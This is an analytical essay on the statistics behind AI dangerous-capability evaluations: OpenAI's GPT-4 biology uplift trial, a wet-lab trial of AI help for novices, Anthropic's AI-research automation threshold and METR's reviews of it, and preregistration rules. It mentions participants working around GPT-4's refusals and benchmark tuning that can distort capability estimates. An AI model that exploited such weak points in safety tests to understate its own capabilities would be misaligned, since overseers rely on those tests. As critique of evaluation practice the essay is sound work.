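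Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had AI help. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. It made no clear difference to innovation, time taken or perceived difficulty.

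The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' larger gains therefore do not show that experts benefit more from AI. The gain in completeness may partly reflect style, because language models write long answers and people do not always note down everything they find.

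OpenAI tested every measure separately for each task and each group of participants, for a total of 50 comparisons. After correcting for this number, it found no statistically significant differences and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

### How the correction works

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so a test of a model that gives no help has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, keeps this chance at 5% or less by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50 comparisons, a result needed a p-value below 0.1% to count as significant.

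The correction is applied to each test separately, so it can miss a pattern across them. Suppose a model improves accuracy on five tasks, with a p-value of 4% on each. The corrected cut-off is 1%, so none of the gains is significant. But luck seldom produces five such gains together. A single test of the combined scores would give a p-value of about 0.005% if the five results were independent, and about 1.2% if the correlation between them were 0.5. Both are below the usual 5% cut-off.

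### Would a pooled test have changed the verdict?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI did not need the Bonferroni correction, which he said is meant for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one looks interesting. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start: whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a test of total accuracy alone, with no correction, would have been statistically significant.

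Marcus is right that this was the natural main test, but OpenAI's report names no primary outcome, and Marcus proposed his after seeing the results. Accuracy was one of only two measures out of five that had improved, so choosing it afterwards raises the chance of a significant result by luck above 5%. Correcting for the five measures alone would set the cut-off at 1%, and the footnote does not give the p-value. The pooled result is stronger evidence of real uplift than "not significant" suggests, but weaker than if OpenAI had named the test in advance.

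Two of Marcus's other arguments are less convincing. The share of experts who scored at least 8 out of 10 was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin tosses landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually able biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised that group's share on every task. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but chance alone would produce a split at least as favorable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

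Whichever test is right, the trial did not show that GPT-4 was harmless. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought OpenAI's conclusion might overstate its results. He made a similar criticism of RAND, a research organization that had tested only whether language models helped people plan a biological attack but concluded that the models do not increase the risk of one.

The verdict could not have affected GPT-4's release, because the standard version was already available to customers. OpenAI meant the trial as an early version of a "tripwire" for later models but had not worked out how large a gain would be dangerous.

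### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Scientists limit false alarms because a false discovery can mislead years of later research. But in a test for danger, hiding a real effect is usually the worse error, and OpenAI acknowledged in its report that false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives.

To see how much the cut-off matters, suppose a trial has 25 people in each group, as OpenAI's did for experts and for students. The model either gives no help or raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and the developer considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that missing a real gain is ten times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard.

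| Cut-off for the p-value | Chance of a false alarm if there is no gain | Chance of missing a real gain | Average cost (one unnecessary safeguard = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 77% | 3.9 |
| 5% | 5% | 21% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.4 |

With the strictest cut-off, the developer would miss the danger three times out of four. The loosest cut-off has the lowest expected loss here, although the developer would then impose safeguards on one harmless model in five. A larger trial could reduce both errors, but it would cost more and, as OpenAI pointed out, expose more people to information about biological weapons.

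### Eight weeks in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether that knowledge would help a beginner with practical work, so Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomized trial. A METR researcher was one of the trial's senior authors.

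*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without instruction, using low-risk materials, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 used only the internet, and the other 77 participants could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

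Active Site preregistered the trial with one primary outcome, completing all three core tasks. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts learned who had used AI. The table gives the main planned results. All the p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI.

| Planned outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
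| Primary: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 76% |
| Secondary: cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 5.9% |
| Secondary: molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 75% |
| Secondary: virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 19% |
| Secondary: RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 29% |
| Supporting: cell culture, regular attenders only | 63% | 80% | 2.5% |

Five people completed the core tasks with the internet alone and four did so with AI, so the primary outcome showed no benefit from AI. The cell culture result falls just short of significance among all participants but is significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. The result for all participants is more reliable, because excluding people after random assignment can make the two groups differ in ways other than AI access. But 12 people were excluded from one group and 13 from the other, so any such bias is probably small.

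Hong and colleagues did not correct the secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons because they reasoned that each task measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks would have set the significance cut-off at 1.25%, and neither cell culture result would have passed. Hong and colleagues still write in their discussion that AI access improved performance on cell culture. The success rates alone are too weak to support such a firm statement, but a planned exploratory analysis also found that the AI group succeeded about six days earlier, with a p-value of 2%.

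The researchers replaced the preregistered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. After the laboratory work ended, they also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little material to reach the original mark. These changes could have affected how many people passed, but the researchers made them before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favor one group.

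### The unplanned models

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, including a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid, and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

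They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Someone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones.

Pooling makes better use of limited data, as it would have in OpenAI's trial, and in both cases it shifts the conclusion towards uplift. Hong and colleagues compared several models and chose one by how well it predicted data held out from fitting. This is a reasonable safeguard, but they did it after seeing that the data provided little information for the planned test. A modest benefit from AI is therefore the most plausible reading of their trial, though the trial has not established it.

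Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the core tasks without labeling the analysis as unplanned. The planned analysis gives 0.24 to 2.62. The difference matters little for safety, because the upper ends are close. A 1.4-fold gain on single tasks could produce a larger gain across a whole project. If three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely.

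### What a null result can rule out

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with AI. The tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. There were five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group, which would have needed at least 13 for a significant result.

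Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose stricter standards for trials of this kind. They measure harmful uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. They recommend that researchers decide in advance on the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, for instance five, and recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it. They also recommend that researchers preregister the trial, if possible through a secure service run by a government AI institute, and report p-values with and without correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks.

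If the result is not significant, they ask for an equivalence test instead of a statement that there was no difference. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that AI has no effect, and a small, noisy trial tends to produce too little evidence to reject it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as a stated bound, so researchers need enough evidence to reject that, which a small, noisy trial usually won't provide. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one against a lower bound and one against an upper bound, but only the upper one matters when the question is whether a model is too helpful.

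A trial passes the upper test if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies below the bound. The interval for Active Site's primary outcome ends at 2.62, so the trial rules out a fivefold increase in the success rate but not a doubling. Whether that is reassuring depends on the bound, and anyone who chooses a bound now already knows which ones the trial would pass.

A bound of five may also be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with double the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Setting the bound lower would require a much larger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power takes about 45 people in each group, while detecting a doubling takes about 440.

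The ratio depends on what researchers choose to count. Vaccaro and colleagues list OpenAI's trial with a ratio of 1.15, but the ratio was 4 for the share of experts who scored at least 8 on the task that Marcus singled out. A developer with a bound of two could pass or fail the same model by choosing between average scores and pass rates, so a preregistration has to specify the measure as well as the bound. Repeating a trial can also change the result. Anthropic's trials of attack planning gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 and later a nonsignificant ratio of 1.5.

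### Newer models and later trials

Active Site tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 was available only in the last two weeks of the trial. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the trial's upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to them.

It is hard to predict how much newer models would change the result. In molecular cloning, the AI models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a more accurate model might fix that. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that part of the difficulty was learning techniques by watching them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the trial may understate what more practiced users could have done with the same models.

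An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people using the internet with people who also had OpenAI's o1 model. It was too small to produce statistically significant results. The paper recommended that future studies focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance. Such studies would help developers design safeguards, but not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

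Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026). The review contrasts this with Active Site's result and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site's trial could not test this because it excluded people with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques.

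GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating laboratory trials about every six months, separately from product launches, because long trials do not fit companies' release schedules. Developers that need an answer before a launch tend to use quicker methods.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an uplift trial of Beam and another open-weight model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither provides material biological uplift, although the sample was small and included an outlier. On a separate test of molecular biology knowledge, Beam scored 48.5%, compared with a reference score of 33% for human experts.

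Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as adding no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. A trial that found little difference between Beam and Kimi K3 would support that rating even if both models gave people substantial help. A small trial is also likely to miss a real difference, and Reflection AI cannot recall the weights if a larger trial later finds one.

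## Anthropic's AI research threshold and METR's reviews

Twice in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. Both times METR, the outside evaluator, concluded that the published evidence could not support such a firm statement. In February Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In August it relied on estimates of its own pace of progress, which were so close to the threshold that the choice of analysis could put them on either side of it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

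### From a model's ability to a company's pace

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) warns that rapid progress from automated research could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and that AI systems with dangerous goals of their own could turn that progress into a catastrophe.

At that time, the question was whether a model could "fully automate the activities needed for R&D in key domains". Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not at or very close to that point. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for the other domains, and in practice asked whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

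The policy that took effect in July bases the threshold on how fast Anthropic is progressing. The threshold has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarizes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities that is twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

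The new wording covers a danger that the old one missed, in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results while people still choose the direction of research. This could speed up progress enormously without full automation. The new threshold also contains a number, unlike the thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons. But outsiders can no longer check whether it has been met by testing a model. They need records of the company's progress over several years, including models it never released.

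### A survey of 16 employees

By February, Opus 4.6 was doing so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule anything out, so Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. The most important question, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

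Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. It then reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the summary counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

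Following up only with the worried respondents can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose that four of the 16 really think the model is close to the threshold and 12 do not, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people then give a worrying answer, three of them by mistake. If the company talks only to those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three worried employees instead of four, because it never talks to the one who ticked the reassuring box by mistake.

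The answer options were a larger problem. An employee who saw a 2% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box, yet only the first opinion supports calling the risk very low. The small number of respondents was another limitation. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all honestly answered "no", up to 17% of all staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

METR rated each of its objections by severity. A significant issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim, and a minor one is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

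| METR's objection | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "less than 50%" | Significant |
| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields | Significant |
| The summary counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
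| Anthropic followed up selectively | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording favored a reassuring answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |

The objection about wording concerns a question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR gave the selective follow-up a low rating because it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

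METR's doubts about employees' judgment came from its own research. In its early-2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gain more from newer tools, but its later data are only weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The 2025 trial shows why the impressions of Anthropic's researchers were a weak basis for ruling out a capability, though it does not show that Opus 4.6 was useless to them.

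### METR's agreement on other evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared its analysis of internal use and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but insufficient. Judging by the published report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion.

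Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist in February, because the public had only just begun using the model. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic could not have established that from the survey.

METR thought the survey's title, wording and selective follow-up could have made the model look less capable than it was. Its other faults did not clearly have that effect. A small sample can err in either direction, and the developers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. The survey probably did not hide a catastrophe-level capability, but it could have affected Anthropic's smaller decision about whether to make its risk reports more comprehensive. Anthropic had committed to do so if it became less confident that the model fell short of the threshold, and five worrying answers out of 16 were a reason to be less confident.

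METR's outside review was also slow. It began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic two final versions on 27 April, one written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's public position that Claude was writing a large majority of the code for its products and AI was making research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

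METR later read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as about two rather than below two.

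In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. An estimate 1.5% below a threshold cannot rule out that the company has reached it, unless AI progress can be measured far more precisely than it can now. That same month, OpenAI treated being unable to rule out that Astra had reached a threshold as a reason to act.

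### Measuring the pace of progress

METR then made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

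The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. In Epoch AI's original index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e<sup>−a(C−D)</sup>), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Models that have taken both old and new benchmarks put them on the same scale, so the index can continue after the old ones saturate.

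The acceleration is the yearly gain in the scores of a company's best models after October 2025, divided by the yearly gain before then. For example, gains of 10 points a year before and 19 points a year afterwards would give an acceleration of 1.9. METR's main estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or method. METR's other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

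The widest differences came from assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks. The formula above treats the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark as much harder than the rest, so it counts a rise from 90% to 95% as nearly four times as large a capability gain as a rise from 50% to 55%. If those last tasks are only slightly harder, recent models have improved less than the index suggests.

The data are too noisy to show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. If the relative margins of error stayed the same, the ratio would have to be above about 2.5 for the whole interval to lie above two, and below about 1.4 for it to lie entirely below two. METR's 1.9 and the private report's 1.97 both fall between those limits.

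METR also compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. If its fastest sustained pace had been 20% above the average, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

A public record that contains only released models can also hide an acceleration inside the company, even if every published score is accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to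 about 1.9.

METR based its overall judgment in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on both the index and evidence that the public cannot see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. News coverage was less cautious. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

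### Why other developers' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

An invented example shows why the explanation matters. Suppose Anthropic's index score rises from 0 to 10 in one year and to 29 in the next. Its yearly gains are 10 and 19, a ratio of 1.9. But if a rival's model scores 12 at the end of the first year, the best score from any company rises by 12 and then by 17, a ratio of 1.4.

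If the rival's model was no better than Anthropic's and tuning for the benchmarks added the extra two points, then real ability rose by 10 and then 19, and the correct ratio is 1.9. But if the benchmarks understated Anthropic's own model, which was really worth 12, the correct ratio is 1.4. The scores fit both explanations, so a better test would give the older models from several companies a new set of tasks of the same kind. If the rivals' scores fell more than Anthropic's, tuning would be the more likely explanation, provided the new tasks didn't happen to suit Anthropic's models.

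Tuning could also distort Anthropic's own trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its index scores compared with Epoch's independent tests. Tuning that increased after October 2025 would inflate the acceleration, but a constant amount would not, because adding five points to every model's score leaves the slopes unchanged. Neither possibility is proven, so benchmark tuning makes METR's estimate less certain but doesn't clearly bias it in either direction.

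### How much of the speed-up came from AI

The threshold also depends on why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, though it called this judgment substantially uncertain.

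With that 80%, the company could reach a factor of two by one measure but not by another. If progress is twice the historical rate and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the historical rate. AI has then multiplied the company's pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's August statement compares research with and without AI, so by that measure the company would still be below two. The threshold that Cotra summarizes compares progress with the past and requires only that AI is a plausible cause, so the company would have reached it.

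Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR considered this very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already called a smaller figure, 4x, very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

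Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress would nevertheless require researchers to get much more work done. Capabilities improve through more computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and the experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of new methods without extra experiments takes nine times as much work. Cotra considers methods improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much work, and settles on about ten times because good ideas become harder to find.

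The result is close to the employees' figure of 12, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure because each step contains an assumption that could change the answer considerably. For example, if methods needed to improve only twice as fast, the required gain before allowing for harder ideas would be four instead of nine.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors progress faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

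The reason is plausible, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no embarrassing result to hide. But the redactions still select evidence by what it shows. If a technique has made research much faster, the data on it are among the best evidence of acceleration and among the most useful to a competitor. Removing what would help rivals therefore tends to leave the public with the weaker evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden case was stronger than the published one. METR itself is more cautious and writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

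Readers can examine the index and its range of 1.1 to 2.9, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are missing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The public cannot check this finding either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

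METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. A company that shows a demo without reporting the number of failed attempts leaves readers without that information.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and saw far more confidential data, so there was much more to redact and the redactions mattered more.

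### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

In early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra quotes its securities filing, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Anthropic stated in an amended filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

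The threshold allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Using the expectation also avoids having to decide whether the past year's figure was 1.9 or 2.0, which the available data could not settle. This is sensible for an early warning, because if Anthropic had waited until a confidence interval as wide as METR's lay entirely above two, it could have been well past the threshold before acting.

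It also raises the question of whether the threshold had already been met in August. Anthropic's central estimate was already just below two, its models were improving quickly, and an expected doubling was enough under the July policy. Anthropic had some reason to hesitate, since it thought the estimate was probably too high. But its public statement covered only the current pace, while the threshold also applied to the expected future pace.

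The three months between the statements delayed a warning that other developers and governments could have used, though given METR's view of the July models, the delay probably did not leave a catastrophic risk undisclosed. Anthropic's incentives had also become more complicated than in a typical danger test, because a lower figure would postpone reaching the threshold, but investors might welcome evidence that the company's research was speeding up.

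### Tests that take too long or need judgment

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its measure of a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons had been doubling every four months under the original measure.

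At that rate, the time horizon grows eightfold in a year. If a model can do tasks that take a person one week, a test a year later needs tasks that take about eight weeks. Paying several experts to complete each task would be slow and expensive, so the new test includes tasks whose human completion time METR had to estimate. If those estimates are twice the true times, the time horizon of a model that can do the tasks will seem twice as long as it is, a difference equal to four months of progress.

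METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train models intensively on programming and mathematics because software can check the answers. Training a model to choose a good research direction is much harder, because people may disagree about the choice or need months to see whether it worked.

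Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the same limitation in its own data. The three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, so Epoch cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much.

Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate of a doubling covers well-specified tasks. If judgment is improving more slowly, the estimate overstates overall progress. Better judgment may also determine how far the acceleration can go, because a laboratory that runs experiments ten times as fast still has to decide which ones are worth running. METR's evaluation-design task tests something close to this skill, but the models produced no useful designs, and that result doesn't show how near they came. They could improve a great deal before producing a design that METR would use.

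## Preregistration and reporting rules for capability tests

Several disputes over these cases arose because nobody had fixed the rules of the test beforehand. OpenAI named no main outcome for its GPT-4 trial, and Anthropic chose which survey answers to follow up after reading them. Preregistration would have settled both points. In tests for dangerous capabilities, though, testers should fix the final plan only after they have tuned the set-up, because committing to a weak set-up will hide what the model can do.

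### PREP-Eval's six phases

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe what they believe is the first comprehensive, step-by-step protocol for evaluating AI. They argue that commercial developers have a strong incentive to make their own systems look better by reporting results selectively. In recent reports, some of the largest developers give little information about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. Similar incentives once led drug companies to hide evidence of side effects, and most countries now make them register their trial plans and get approval before starting a trial.

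The project's page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, divides an evaluation into six phases:

1. **Goals.** The team records why it is running the evaluation, what it is testing and what would count as success. It also lists its resources, constraints and risks.
2. **Design.** It compares the available methods, justifies its choice and specifies how it will analyze the data.
3. **Plan.** It drafts a timeline, asks others to review it, and submits the whole plan to a repository that records the date.
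4. **Data collection.** It runs pilot tests, documents any changes they lead to, and then collects and cleans the full data.
5. **Analysis.** It looks for unexpected patterns, carries out the planned analysis and tests the assumptions behind it.
6. **Conclusions.** It interprets the results, reviews what went wrong, and files a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

A team can return to an earlier phase at any time, and in phase 5 it can adjust its analysis after a first look at the data. A developer that disliked its first result could therefore change the analysis, but anyone who compared the registered plan with the final report would see the change.

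The order of the phases is awkward for tests of dangerous capabilities because the team registers its plan before running any pilots. It would have to choose a prompt and a scaffold before learning which ones work, then document a long series of changes. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems, but no example tests a model against a dangerous-capability threshold.

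### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. Someone who studies an existing language model can privately try many versions of an analysis and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for research that uses models to label data. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, then registers them with a precise rule for which future models are eligible. Only the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards counts.

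They tried this on two tasks with known answers, imagining a researcher who wanted a false result. In one task, models judged whether a person or AI had written each peer review in a set from 2020. People had presumably written all of them, so a manipulation succeeded if the model labeled at least 3% as AI-written. In the other, models read what people had eaten on two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, and a manipulation succeeded if the model chose it in at least 53% of cases.

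The researchers tested 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies, varying the wording of the prompt, the examples in it and the randomness of the answers. When a configuration produced the false result on one model, it failed to reproduce it on the next model released in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. Fourteen of the models were already available when Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan in March 2026. The first eligible model after that was xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced false results on the model before it, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%, even if the cases were independent.

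The 72.7% failure rate is close to what luck alone would produce. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of days would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs, so if every false result had been luck of this kind, about 69% would have failed on the next model. The protocol is still useful for its purpose, which is to catch lucky results. But the figure is weak evidence that deliberately biased prompts also stop working. Over a quarter of the false results did carry over, and a prompt that pushes every model in the same direction would pass this test.

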